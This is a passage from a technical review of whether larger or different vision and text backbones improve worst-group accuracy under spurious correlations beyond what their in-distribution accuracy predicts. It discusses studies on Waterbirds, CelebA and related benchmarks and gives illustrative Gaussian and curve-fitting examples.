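Practitioners often have no group labels, so they can't reweight groups. Pham and colleagues therefore tested the effect of model size under ERM, on Waterbirds, MultiNLI and two CelebA tasks. The CelebA tasks were the usual hair-colour task and a lipstick-detection task in which earrings were the spurious feature.

Pham and colleagues varied depth with ResNets from 18 to 152 layers and with VGG, an older image network. They varied width with ResNet-18 at a quarter, half, three quarters and all of its normal width, and with MobileNetV2, a small network for phones. For MultiNLI, they varied BERT's depth and width. They trained the ResNet and BERT models from both pretrained and random weights. Within each series, they used the same training settings for all models and trained until accuracy on the training data was close to 100%. To reduce noise,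 they averaged group errors over the last ten passes through the data and repeated the experiments with reshuffled data splits.

Larger pretrained models had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, whether the extra size came from depth or width, but size made no significant difference on either CelebA task. For models trained from random weights, size neither raised nor lowered worst-group accuracy on any dataset.

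Pham and colleagues say that moving from a pretrained ResNet-18 to a ResNet-152 on Waterbirds "decreases the worst-group error by approximately 18.39%". This could mean percentage points or a relative reduction. Their summary of ERM results lists a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% on Waterbirds, which is an error of about 60%. From that starting error, a relative reduction of 18.39% would be about 11 percentage points.

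That WGA is also far below the 74.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues got with a ResNet-50, so these training settings left a lot of room for improvement. A larger network might gain less under settings that already give a higher WGA.

The flat result on CelebA doesn't rule out a small gain, because random error on the 180 blond men in the standard test set could easily hide three or four points.

Pham and colleagues also measured average ID error, but they only plot it as curves, and their discussion of model size concerns the worst group. They don't test whether the worst-group gain on Waterbirds was larger than the change in average error would predict.

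### Class imbalance can hide the effect of size

The worst group can be hard to classify for two reasons. In CelebA, gender is a misleading spurious feature for blond men, who also belong to a rare class, since only 15% of the training images show blond people. When a model's confidence is low, it will tend to predict "not blond" for both men and women. If a larger model depends less on gender but still favors the common class, its WGA may hardly change.

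LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, separated the two problems by balancing the classes, which requires class labels but no group information. They fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, from 3.4 to 87.7 million parameters, on Waterbirds and CelebA. They also fine-tuned five sizes of BERT, from 4.4 to 109 million parameters, on CivilComments and MultiNLI. Every ConvNeXt-V2 was pretrained on ImageNet-1k, so the larger models didn't have more pretraining images.

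Researchers can balance classes by discarding examples from the larger class (subsetting), drawing examples from the smaller class more often (upsampling), or giving the smaller class's examples more weight in the loss (upweighting). LaBonte and colleagues also tried discarding some of the larger class and then upsampling the smaller one to make up the remaining difference.

The best class-balancing method depends on whether the minority examples are in the rare class or the common one. On CelebA, subsetting keeps all 1,387 blond men and raises their share of the training data from 0.9% to 2.9%. On Waterbirds, it discards about 70% of the landbirds, leaving about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. Upsampling and upweighting keep all the data, but on CelebA and CivilComments their WGA fell sharply during long training, until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think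 the models overfitted to the few minority examples in the rare class, which they trained on repeatedly.

With suitable balancing, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy (WGA). The gains, probably in percentage points, were up to 12% for models that interpolated the training data and up to 40% for models that didn't. Without balancing, or with the wrong balancing method, WGA stayed flat or fell as models grew, most severely on CivilComments.

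On Waterbirds and CelebA, WGA kept rising well after models were large enough to interpolate, or fit all their training data. On CivilComments it fell slightly beyond that point. No BERT model interpolated MultiNLI, where WGA rose strongly with size. The memorisation account of 2020 therefore doesn't imply that every interpolating model gets worse with size. LaBonte and colleagues say it is unclear why the datasets differ.

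They also repeated the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues. On Waterbirds, class balancing made the benefit of size much larger, whether they trained the whole network or only its last layer. On CelebA, it raised WGA at every size but left the trend flat, although ConvNeXt-V2 improved with size on the same task. A flat trend in one family is therefore weak evidence that size doesn't matter in another.

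The gain of up to 40% is hard to interpret without ID accuracy. A BERT with 4.4 million parameters is probably much worse than BERT-Base on ordinary examples too, so general improvement could account for much of the difference. LaBonte and colleagues also plot average training accuracy, which rose with size whether or not they balanced the classes. They conclude that average accuracy and WGA respond very differently to size. But training accuracy is a poor substitute for ID accuracy, because models that have all reached 100% on the training data can still differ in ID accuracy.

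### Newer backbones

In *A²*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) extend the range past a billion parameters by testing four sizes of DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on images without labels. They kept each network fixed and fitted a logistic regression to its features, without using group labels. On Waterbirds they also tested images enlarged from 224 to 518 pixels on each side, which adds no detail but lets the network process each image in more pieces. In their cat-or-dog task, all training cats were indoors and all training dogs outdoors, and the test images reversed this.

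| DINOv2 size | Waterbirds, average / WGA (%) | Waterbirds with enlarged images, average / WGA (%) | Cat or dog, average / WGA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, 21 million parameters | 88.7 / 72.7 | 91.9 / 81.6 | 59.8 / 56.0 |
| B, 86 million | 94.4 / 84.0 | 96.3 / 89.9 | 68.5 / 68.2 |
| L, 300 million | 96.9 / 89.3 | 97.7 / 90.3 | 80.0 / 79.2 |
| G, 1.1 billion | 97.8 / 92.8 | – | 78.6 / 76.8 |

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by 20 points from the smallest model to the largest, and average accuracy also rose. On the cat-or-dog task, both rose with model size up to 300 million parameters and then fell slightly.

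Larger networks weren't better in every respect. Rammohan and colleagues measured the share of each network's attention (the weight it gives to different parts of the image) that fell inside a box around the bird. In DINOv3, a newer family, this share dropped from 76.7% in a network with 21 million parameters to 57.7% in one with 6.7 billion.

They then separated finding the bird from representing it, by using one DINOv2 model to choose a crop of the image and another to compute features from that crop. With the smallest model choosing the crop, using a larger model for the features raised WGA on Waterbirds from 80.4% to 94.4%. With the largest model computing the features, replacing the smallest crop model with the largest lowered WGA from 94.4% to 89.9%. So the gain from size in these experiments came from richer features, not from finding the bird more accurately.

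Larger models also had higher WGA in two other comparisons from 2026. *Peel, Don't Whack* fine-tuned six backbones with ERM on a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts, and WGA ranged from 54.7% to 85.4%, but the backbones differed in pretraining as well as size. The larger of two image networks from CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, scored highest, only four points above the smaller one's 81.4%.

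*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tested three sizes of CLIP on Waterbirds, using training data in which the background always matched the bird. Average accuracy rose from 93.4% to 96.8% and WGA from 90.6% to 94.0%. Nearly all the WGA gain was between the two smaller models. SigLIP 2, a similar family, showed the same pattern. These results come from a method designed to make features less sensitive to the background, so they don't show how size affects ordinary training.

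Pretraining can also change WGA when model size stays the same. In *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025), a vision transformer trained with ERM had a WGA of 49.4% on Waterbirds after pretraining on ImageNet-1k and 69.9% after pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k.

### Why WGA against size is not enough

A curve of worst-group accuracy against model size can't by itself show whether larger models gain more worst-group accuracy than their in-distribution accuracy predicts, because it doesn't compare them with smaller models that have the same in-distribution accuracy.

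The enlarged images in the DINOv2 table allow a rough comparison of that kind. The 86-million-parameter model with enlarged images had an average accuracy of 96.3% and a WGA of 89.9%, while the 300-million-parameter model with normal images had 96.9% and 89.3%. Enlarging the images therefore gave the smaller model almost the same average accuracy and WGA as a network more than three times as large, which suggests no special benefit from size.

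In the same comparison, the largest model's WGA is 2.5 points higher than that of the 300-million-parameter model with enlarged images, while their average accuracies are almost equal (97.8% and 97.7%). The WGA gap could easily be chance if the worst group for both models was the same group of waterbirds. Each such group has 642 test images, so the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 points, treating the two models' errors as independent.

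Even this comparison uses average test-set accuracy, not ID accuracy. Minority groups account for about half of that average, so the two columns move together partly by construction.

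## Does worst-group accuracy follow in-distribution accuracy across backbones?

A proper test needs many backbones fine-tuned in similar ways, and an ID accuracy that weights the groups as the training data do. Izmailov and colleagues come closest. They fine-tuned 78 models on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA, 40 on FMoW and 40 on CXR-14, and plotted each model's WGA against its ID accuracy. They used ERM, but gave the rare class more weight on CXR-14.

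### The models and the four fits

The models include five ResNets, from 18 to 152 layers, and four sizes each of ConvNeXt and vision transformer (ViT). AlexNet and VGG are the oldest designs, and ConvNeXt-XLarge and ViT-Huge are among the largest. Most networks were pretrained on labelled images from ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-22k, and others on images without labels. The paper lists only about 45 distinct combinations of network and pretraining, so many of the 78 points are presumably repeat runs or close variants.

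Within each dataset, all networks had the same training settings, which removes one source of variation. But the settings came from earlier work with ResNet-50 and didn't suit some of the vision transformers.

They fitted a straight line to each plot on ordinary axes, not on the probit scale. The slope is the change in WGA, in points, per one-point increase in ID accuracy.

| Dataset | Models | Slope | r² | Shape |
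|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78 | 8.3 | 0.9 | many models near 20% WGA at different ID accuracies |
| CelebA | 78 | 3.9 | 0.9 | little relation among the best models, at 40–50% WGA |
| FMoW | 40 | 1.1 | 0.9 | linear |
| CXR-14 (AUC in place of accuracy) | 40 | 0.7 | 0.7 | roughly linear |

An r² of 0.9 indicates that WGA follows ID accuracy closely across the whole collection, from the weakest networks to the strongest. It can be this high even if ID accuracy barely predicts which of the good models has the best WGA.

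An r² of 0.9 also leaves room for a lot of scatter. If the models' WGAs have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard deviation around the line is 20 × √0.1, or about six points. A single large backbone would have to lie well over six points above the line to stand out.

### FMoW and CXR-14

On FMoW, a network with ten points more average accuracy has about eleven points more worst-region accuracy, so the gap between the regions hardly changes as networks improve. This agrees with the close fit Miller and colleagues found on the same dataset. But Izmailov and colleagues had the resources to test only the smaller ConvNeXts on FMoW, so the plot provides less evidence about the largest backbones.

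The CXR-14 trend is partly built into the measure. The AUC for all patients is an average of the AUC for patients with a chest drain and the AUC for patients without one, weighted by how many sick patients of each kind there are. In the validation data, 204 of the 504 sick patients have no drain. If the test data have the same mix,

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{all}} \approx 0.4\,\text{AUC}_{\text{no drain}} + 0.6\,\text{AUC}_{\text{drain}}$$

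If we also assume that patients without a drain are always the worse group, a slope of 0.7 means that their AUC rises by 0.7 points for each one-point rise in overall AUC. The AUC for patients with a drain must then rise by (1 − 0.4 × 0.7) / 0.6, or 1.2 points. On these assumptions, better networks improved most on patients with a drain, whose treatment reveals the diagnosis.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

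The slope on Waterbirds is much steeper, at 8.3 points of worst-group accuracy per point of ID accuracy. If both minority groups gained 8.3 points, ID accuracy would rise by about 0.4 points, because they make up 5% of the training data. The other 0.6 points would have to come from the majority groups, so networks along this line also get better at the easy images.

The line fits the weaker models poorly. Many of them have a WGA of about 20%, and Izmailov and colleagues saw little correlation between WGA and ID accuracy among these models. Probit axes wouldn't remove this flat stretch, since models with the same WGA have the same value on any scale. Sampling error is about 1.6 points for a WGA of 20% measured on 642 images, which is too small to explain the flat stretch.

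Training settings might explain some of it, since the ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained with a strong penalty on large weights also had a WGA of about 21%. Some models in the flat stretch may be transformers that the shared settings did not suit.

A flat stretch at the bottom also affects predictions at the top. Kirichenko and colleagues' ResNet-50 has an ID accuracy of 98.1% and a WGA of 74.9%. If WGA rose from there by 8.3 points per point of ID accuracy, a network would need an ID accuracy of 99.8% to reach 88.9%, the WGA of a ConvNeXt-Large. That seems implausibly high. If this ResNet-50 is typical, the relation is probably steeper near the top than the fitted line, and the line predicts too little WGA for the best models. Many of those models are large, so they would appear to have effective robustness only because a straight line was fitted to a curved relation.

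On CelebA, the model with the highest WGA didn't have the highest ID accuracy. A ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet-1k had the highest WGA, 51%, with an ID accuracy of 95.45%. ConvNeXt-XLarge had a higher ID accuracy, 96.2%. Based on the fitted slope, its WGA should be 2.9 points higher than the ResNet-101's, but it was lower.

This one reversal is weak evidence against a trend. Each WGA has a standard error of about 3.7 points, and the highest of 78 noisy scores is probably an overestimate. Weight decay also affects WGA. In a separate experiment, a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA without weight decay had a WGA about five points lower than with the best setting.

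The same noise makes differences within the 40–50% range hard to interpret. If every model there had a true WGA of 45%, and each were tested on its own sample of 180 blond men, most scores would fall between 38% and 52%. The models share their test images, so the real scatter should be somewhat smaller. The relation among the best CelebA models might be flat, or it might have a modest slope that is too small to detect with 180 images. There is no sign that the largest ConvNeXt gets extra WGA on CelebA from ordinary fine-tuning.

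### Are vision transformers above the trend?

Claims about architecture need the same check as claims about size. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, argued that vision transformers pretrained on a large dataset are more robust than convolutional networks, the older type of image network that includes ResNets. They fine-tuned both types with ERM and took their convolutional networks from Big Transfer (BiT), a family based on ResNet.

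On Waterbirds, their ViT-B/16 had a worst-group accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 80.5% for the largest BiT network, which has more than twice as many parameters. But the transformer also had higher average accuracy, so we would expect part of its lead from any model with that average accuracy.

Ghosal and colleagues didn't calculate effective robustness, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The last column below gives this estimate, which is each transformer's distance from a line fitted to the six BiT networks on the probit scale.

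| Model | Parameters (millions) | Pretraining | Average / WGA (%) | Distance from the BiT line (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86.1 | ImageNet-21k | 96.8 / 89.3 | +3.3 |
| ViT-S/16 | 21.8 | ImageNet-21k | 96.3 / 85.5 | +1.1 |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 5.6 | ImageNet-21k | 89.5 / 71.7 | +3.6 |
| BiT-M-R50x3 | 211 | ImageNet-21k | 94.9 / 80.5 | used for the line |
| BiT-M-R101x1 | 42.5 | ImageNet-21k | 94.1 / 77.5 | used for the line |
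| BiT-M-R50x1 | 23.5 | ImageNet-21k | 92.1 / 75.1 | used for the line |
| DeiT-B/16 | 86.1 | ImageNet-1k | 85.9 / 44.6 | −16.8 |
| DeiT-S/16 | 21.8 | ImageNet-1k | 84.5 / 46.7 | −12.3 |
| DeiT-Ti/16 | 5.6 | ImageNet-1k | 83.4 / 41.8 | −15.5 |
| BiT-S-R50x3 | 211 | ImageNet-1k | 87.0 / 60.3 | used for the line |
| BiT-S-R101x1 | 42.5 | ImageNet-1k | 87.3 / 64.9 | used for the line |
| BiT-S-R50x1 | 23.5 | ImageNet-1k | 86.3 / 63.5 | used for the line |

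ViT-B/16's worst-group accuracy (WGA) is 8.8 points higher than the largest BiT network's, but only 3.3 points higher than the line predicts from its in-distribution accuracy. Its WGA had a standard deviation of nearly two points over three runs.

A DeiT has the same architecture as the ViT of its size and differs only in its pretraining data and how those images were altered. All three DeiTs lie more than 12 points below the line, while the ViTs lie slightly above it, so the surplus can't be a fixed property of the transformer design. Size didn't reliably help the ImageNet-1k networks. The largest of the three BiT-S models had the lowest WGA, and DeiT-B scored below DeiT-S.

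The choice of reference models can create an apparent effect of size. Fitting the line to only the three BiT networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k gives the ViTs surpluses of 0.9, 2.4 and 5.0 points, from the smallest model to the largest. When the fit includes all six BiT networks, the surpluses do not rise steadily with size.

The horizontal axis probably shows plain average accuracy over the test set, where minority groups make up half the examples, rather than ID accuracy. The BiT networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k average 86–87% on this axis, whereas a well-trained ResNet-50 with the same pretraining data has an ID accuracy of 97–98%.

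Better evidence for transformers comes from CelebA, where Ghosal and colleagues used grey hair instead of blond hair as the label. Grey-haired women are the rare case, since 3,208 of the 4,010 grey-haired people in the training data are men. ViT-B/16 and the largest BiT network had almost the same average accuracy (97.4% and 97.3%), but their WGAs were 94.1% and 89.8%. ViT-S/16 had lower average accuracy than that BiT network, but its WGA was still 1.7 points higher. The 4.3-point gap between ViT-B/16 and BiT looks like effective robustness, though the reported spread of about half a point over three runs doesn't include the error from a small test group.

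Three further experiments looked for the reason:

- Ghosal and colleagues pasted the same bird onto a water and a land background and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. It did for 93.9% of pairs with ViT-B/16 and 92.9% with the largest BiT network, a much smaller difference than the one in WGA. The 11,788 pairs match the total number of birds in the training, validation and test sets, so many of the birds were probably familiar to the networks.
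- When they removed 90% of the waterbirds on land from the training data, a BiT network fell almost to chance on its worst group, while ViT-S/16 declined less. That suggests the transformer learns more from a few minority examples. But ViT-S/16 had about four points more average accuracy to begin with.
- Stopping each image patch from using information from distant patches lowered the WGA of ViT-B/16 on both Waterbirds and CelebA. They concluded that attention across the whole image makes transformers robust. However, they applied the restriction only at test time, to a network that had trained without it, and almost any such change could do damage.

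They also found that the average test accuracy of ViT-S/16 on Waterbirds stopped rising after 30 passes through the training data, while its accuracy on minority examples kept rising until about the 50th. Two copies of one network can therefore have the same average accuracy and different WGAs just because one trained for longer.

Izmailov and colleagues countered the claim about transformers with results from a convolutional network. Their ConvNeXt-Large, pretrained on ImageNet-22k and then on ImageNet-1k, reached 88.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, only 0.4 points below ViT-B/16. Across all their models, they saw no qualitative difference between transformers and convolutional networks.

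This comparison shows that a convolutional network can match the best transformer result, but it doesn't rule out a small advantage for transformers. It compares a Large network with a Base one, and the shared training settings put some transformers at a disadvantage. The scatter in the results could also easily hide a real surplus of a few points.

### Would other benchmarks give the same answer?

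Four datasets are a small sample, and spurious-correlation benchmarks may not all measure the same thing. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published WGAs for many training methods designed to reduce reliance on spurious features. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA and negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, which contains objects photographed in different contexts. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++.

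To explain the disagreement, they measured how much of each benchmark's difficulty comes from the spurious feature. They trained one model with ERM and another with a reweighted loss, then compared the probabilities that the two models give to the correct labels in the worst group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

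A high K means discouraging the shortcut helps the worst group a lot. K was 2.39 on CelebA and 1.32 on Waterbirds, but −0.15 on MultiNLI and −0.47 on NICO++. It was also low on Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs grouped by world region.

These values suggest that a linear trend is most likely where K is low. If a group is hard for reasons other than a misleading cue, a generally better network should do better on it too. FMoW, whose groups are regions like Dollar Street's, has a linear trend, while the trend is less regular on CelebA and Waterbirds, where K is high. This is only a guess from a few datasets, and Bell and colleagues didn't calculate K for FMoW. They also compared training methods, not backbones, so their results don't show that the ranking of backbones would change between benchmarks.

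Bell and colleagues expected benchmarks with similar K to rank methods similarly, but MultiNLI's rankings didn't match the others. They concluded that MultiNLI isn't a valid benchmark for spurious correlations, which its creators never intended it to be. A clean trend on MultiNLI would therefore be weak evidence for a similar trend on Waterbirds.

### Other measures of accuracy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets. They report that WGA rises linearly with adjusted accuracy, which is accuracy on test data with equal-sized groups. They interpret this as consistent with accuracy on the line. But on Waterbirds, the worst group's accuracy makes up a quarter of adjusted accuracy, so a link between WGA and adjusted accuracy is much less surprising there than a link between WGA and ID accuracy.

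They also found that worst-case precision falls as WGA rises. A class's precision is the share of examples predicted to be in that class that actually are. As an invented example, suppose 150 of 1,000 people are blond, blond men are the worst group, and a model correctly identifies 120 of the blond people but wrongly labels 17 others blond. Its precision on the blond class is 88%. If the model predicts "blond" more readily, it might correctly identify 141 blond people but wrongly include 68 others. WGA could rise, but precision falls to 67% and overall accuracy falls from 95.3% to 92.3%. So among models that differ in how readily they predict the rare class, ID accuracy can fall as WGA rises, even when their features are equally good.

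A comparison of stopping rules gives more direct evidence of a loose link. For many methods on six datasets, Yang and colleagues chose the point in training with the highest overall validation accuracy. WGA at that point averaged 15 points below the best in the same training run, and 18.6 points below on CelebA. When they chose by worst-class accuracy instead, the average gap was only 1.8 points. If WGA followed overall accuracy closely during training, choosing by overall accuracy would have worked nearly as well.

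Yang and colleagues also varied the backbone. On the image datasets, neither ResNets nor vision transformers had consistently higher worst-group accuracy. On text, BERT-base was already competitive with other language models. More pretraining data helped more consistently. Worst-group accuracy rose from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k, and rose again with SWAG, which is larger still.

### Newer backbones

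No one seems to have repeated the 2022 test with backbones from 2025 and 2026. Many recent papers on spurious correlations compare training methods and keep the old networks so that their results can be compared with earlier ones. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA.

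*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) uses varied pretrained image backbones on Waterbirds and three other datasets. But it pairs them as teachers and students to test whether a strong network can learn from a weaker one's labels, and doesn't test for a trend between ID accuracy and WGA. The DINOv2 results of Rammohan and colleagues cover a newer model family, but they include only four sizes of one design, so they can't replace a plot of many fine-tuned models.

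## Why can the trend bend or reverse under a spurious correlation?

The flat stretch among the weaker networks on Waterbirds suggests that worst-group accuracy (WGA) doesn't always rise linearly with in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Models differ in how well they recognise the core feature and how much they rely on the spurious one. Differences in reliance can bend the trend or make it slope downwards.

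### A curve in place of a line

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *On the nonlinear correlation of ML performance between data subpopulations*, trained 500 image networks on each of six datasets to find the shape of the relation. They fine-tuned each of five architectures pretrained on ImageNet, from MobileNetV3-small to ResNet-101, with every combination of five learning rates, five batch sizes and four training lengths.

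Three of the datasets contain a spurious correlation. One is a cat-or-dog task in which 88% of the training cats are indoors and 88% of the dogs are outdoors. Another is a version of Waterbirds with a weaker correlation than usual, where 80% of each kind of bird has the matching background. In the third, which uses CIFAR-10 pictures of planes, birds, cars and horses, the model must separate things that move by air from things that move by land. Most of the air pictures in training show planes and most of the land pictures show horses, so whether a picture shows a vehicle or an animal predicts the label for most of the training set. In the other three datasets, one kind of picture is rare (cartoons among photographs, for example) but has no link to the label.

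For each network, they plotted accuracy in the rarer context against accuracy in the more common one. They call these contexts the minority and majority subpopulations, which differ from the minority and majority groups used so far. On Waterbirds, their majority subpopulation is every picture with a water background, including pictures of landbirds, for which that background is misleading.

The points formed a narrow curve that bent upwards, strongly on the three datasets with a spurious correlation and slightly on the others. With a spurious correlation, networks that did better in the common context did worse in the rare one over part of the curve. Plots of out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy against ID accuracy were also curved, because both are weighted averages of the accuracies in the two contexts (typically 90% common and 10% rare for ID, and half each for OOD).

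The probit scale straightened the relation on the datasets without a spurious correlation, but the points still followed a curve on the datasets with one. So the usual way to straighten a curved trend may fail on the benchmarks this report is about.

To check that the correlation causes the bend, Liang and colleagues varied how strongly the label correlated with whether an image showed a vehicle or an animal in the CIFAR-10 task. They used four levels of correlation and held everything else fixed. Every training set had 5,000 images from each class, and 6,000 of the 10,000 images showed vehicles while the rest showed animals. The test data stayed the same. The relation bent more as the correlation got stronger.

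The bend also appeared among networks with the same training length, among networks trained from random weights, and with three training methods designed for distribution shift. On the cat-or-dog task, all five architectures lay on the same curve. This comparison is the study's closest to a test of model size, and it shows no sign that a ResNet-101 is more accurate in the rare context than a smaller network with the same accuracy in the common one. But Liang and colleagues didn't calculate each architecture's distance from the curve, and a ResNet-101 is small compared with the largest ConvNeXts and vision transformers.

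Their theoretical explanation is less convincing than their experiments. They prove that the accuracy gap between two contexts is

$$\text{gap} = \big|P(\text{cat} \mid \text{indoors}) - P(\text{cat} \mid \text{outdoors})\big| \times \big|A_{\text{cat}} - A_{\text{dog}}\big|$$

written here for the cat-or-dog task, where $A_{\text{cat}}$ and $A_{\text{dog}}$ are the accuracies on each animal. Suppose 88% of indoor pictures and 12% of outdoor pictures show cats, and a network gets 95% of cats and 85% of dogs right. The gap is then 0.76 × 10, or 7.6 points. If networks differ mainly in how readily they answer "cat", the two accuracies trade off along a curve, and so the gap changes along a curve as well.

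However, the proof assumes that cats look the same indoors and outdoors, so the network has no visible background to use as a shortcut. The formula therefore describes a gap that arises because the contexts contain different mixtures of animals, and leaves out any effect of the shortcut.

A simulation in the same paper does include a shortcut, with majority and minority groups as we define them. Liang and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to 3,000 simulated examples and again found a curve, which bent more when the majority group was larger or there were more spurious features. Once the simulated models finished training, they clustered in one place and the curve disappeared, whereas on the real datasets it remained at every training length.

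Spurious correlations also make OOD accuracy harder to predict without labels. Liang and colleagues found that one method, which uses how often pairs of models agree, overestimates accuracy when a spurious correlation is present, probably because models that use the same shortcut make the same mistakes. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares such prediction methods, found that they failed on datasets whose groups come from a strong spurious correlation. Within single categories of the image dataset PACS, where that correlation is absent, five of the methods had average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 with the true accuracies.

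### A small Gaussian model

A model with two features illustrates how a trend can be straight in one collection of classifiers and bent in another. The model is not based on data.

Let the label y be +1 or −1. The core feature equals cy plus noise, and the spurious feature equals sa plus noise, where a = y in the majority group and a = −y in the minority group. Both noises are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, so c and s are the strengths of the two features. A linear classifier adds the features with weights cos t and sin t and predicts the sign of the sum:

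$$\hat{y} = \text{sign}\big(\cos t \cdot x_{\text{core}} + \sin t \cdot x_{\text{spurious}}\big)$$

At an angle t of 0° it uses only the core feature, and at 90° only the spurious one. The squared weights add up to 1, so the noise in the sum also has variance 1. The sum has the correct sign with probability

$$A_{\text{maj}} = \Phi(c\cos t + s\sin t), \qquad A_{\text{min}} = \Phi(c\cos t - s\sin t)$$

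On the probit scale, Φ disappears and only the expressions in brackets remain.

Suppose models differ only in c, perhaps because some backbones represent birds more clearly. Raising c by 1 raises both probit accuracies by cos t, so the models lie on a line with a slope of 1, 2s sin t below the line of equal accuracy.

If models instead differ only in the angle, those with a smaller angle put less weight on the spurious feature, which raises minority-group accuracy and usually lowers majority-group accuracy slightly. When c = s, the two probit accuracies trace an arc of a circle, so the trend is curved on both ordinary and probit axes. The table uses c = s = 2 and a training set in which the majority group makes up 95%, as in Waterbirds.

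| Angle t | Majority accuracy (%) | Minority accuracy = WGA (%) | ID accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 99.8 | 50.0 | 97.3 |
| 30° | 99.7 | 76.8 | 98.5 |
| 15° | 99.3 | 92.1 | 98.9 |
| 0° | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.7 |

Moving from 45° to 30° raises WGA from 50% to about 77%, while majority accuracy barely changes. ID accuracy also rises, because it includes the minority group. But between 15° and 0°, ID accuracy falls by 1.2 points while WGA keeps rising, so the trend reverses. The classifiers in the first and last rows have nearly the same ID accuracy, but their WGAs are 50% and 98%.

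Real backbones probably differ in both respects, because a classifier trained on a clearer core feature gains less from using the background. We can add this to the model by letting training find the angle with the highest ID accuracy. The next table shows the results for s = 2 and the same 95% majority.

| Core strength c | Best angle for ID accuracy | ID accuracy (%) | WGA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
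| 0.5 | 73° | 93.3 | 3.8 |
| 1.0 | 42° | 94.6 | 28.0 |
| 1.5 | 24° | 97.2 | 70.8 |
| 2.0 | 17° | 98.9 | 90.4 |
| 2.5 | 14° | 99.7 | 97.5 |

WGA rises by about 19 points per point of ID accuracy between the first two rows and by about 9 between the last two. On the probit scale, the slope falls even more, from about 11 to 1.5. This curve flattens where Liang and colleagues' curve steepens, so a spurious correlation alone doesn't determine which way the trend bends. The direction depends on how core strength and angle vary together across the models.

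In this second table, every gain in WGA comes from a better core feature, and all five classifiers lie on the same curve. A larger backbone that improved only the core feature would therefore have no effective robustness, however much WGA it gained. To rise above the curve, it would need to rely on the spurious feature less than training for average accuracy would make it. The 0° classifier in the first table does this, and its WGA is about 20 points above the curve at an ID accuracy of 97.7%.

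We can't control the angle with ordinary fine-tuning, but refitting the last layer on group-balanced data brings it close to 0° for every backbone. The backbones then differ mainly in the strength of the core feature.

### How a straight line invents effective robustness

Suppose that four small models have ID accuracies of 90%, 92%, 94% and 96%, and that all models follow the curve

$$\text{WGA} = 20 + 0.8\,(\text{ID accuracy} - 90)^2$$

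In this example, which uses invented figures, a larger model with 98% in-distribution (ID) accuracy lies on the same curve as four small models, so its true effective robustness is zero. An analyst who doesn't know the curve fits a straight line to the four small models, once on ordinary axes and once on probit axes.

| ID accuracy (%) | WGA (%) | Ordinary line predicts (%) | Distance (points) | Probit line predicts (%) | Distance (points) |
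|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20.0 | 16.8 | +3.2 | 18.5 | +1.5 |
| 92 | 23.2 | 26.4 | −3.2 | 24.9 | −1.7 |
| 94 | 32.8 | 36.0 | −3.2 | 34.0 | −1.2 |
| 96 | 48.8 | 45.6 | +3.2 | 47.4 | +1.4 |
| 98 (larger model) | 71.2 | 55.2 | +16.0 | 68.2 | +3.0 |

The ordinary line puts the larger model 16 points above the trend. The probit line reduces this to 3 points but doesn't remove it.

A straight line can fit the small models well even if the trend bends. The ordinary line has an r² of 0.92 on these models, about the same as the lines that Izmailov and colleagues fitted to Waterbirds and CelebA. The models' distances from the line are a better warning of a bend. The weakest and strongest small models lie above the line and the two between them lie below it, as happens when a straight line crosses a curve.

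We can also check the line on a small model before trusting it on a large one. If we fit the ordinary line to only the first three models, it predicts a WGA of 38.1% for the fourth, which is 10.7 points too low. The fourth model is small, yet it also appears to have effective robustness, so the surplus can't be due to size.

Adding the larger model to the fit cuts its surplus from 16 points to 6.4, which is still a large false gain. Fitting a curve reduces this false gain more, although curves can be very inaccurate outside the range of the data.

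A bent trend can also give a useless model effective robustness. Liang and colleagues consider a classifier that flips a coin for each image to choose which of two models to use. Its accuracies lie on the straight line between those of the two models. Mixing the weakest and strongest models in the table this way gives 94% ID accuracy and 45.6% WGA. The curve gives only 32.8% WGA at that ID accuracy, so the mixture has nearly 13 points of effective robustness even though it is worse than the stronger model on both measures.

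A fitted line can also hide a real advantage of size. If the relation flattens at high accuracy, as in the Gaussian model, a line fitted to weaker models predicts too high a worst-group accuracy for the best ones.

### When memorising wrong labels reverses the trend

In the Gaussian model, ID accuracy and WGA move in opposite directions only over a narrow range of angles. Sanyal and colleagues produced a much broader reversal by training networks on wrong labels.

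The first experiment used coloured handwritten digits. The task was to decide whether a digit was below five, and colour was correlated with the label. Small networks were trained on data with a chosen share of wrong labels until they made no training errors. The OOD test data had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when few labels were wrong, but lower OOD accuracy when many were.

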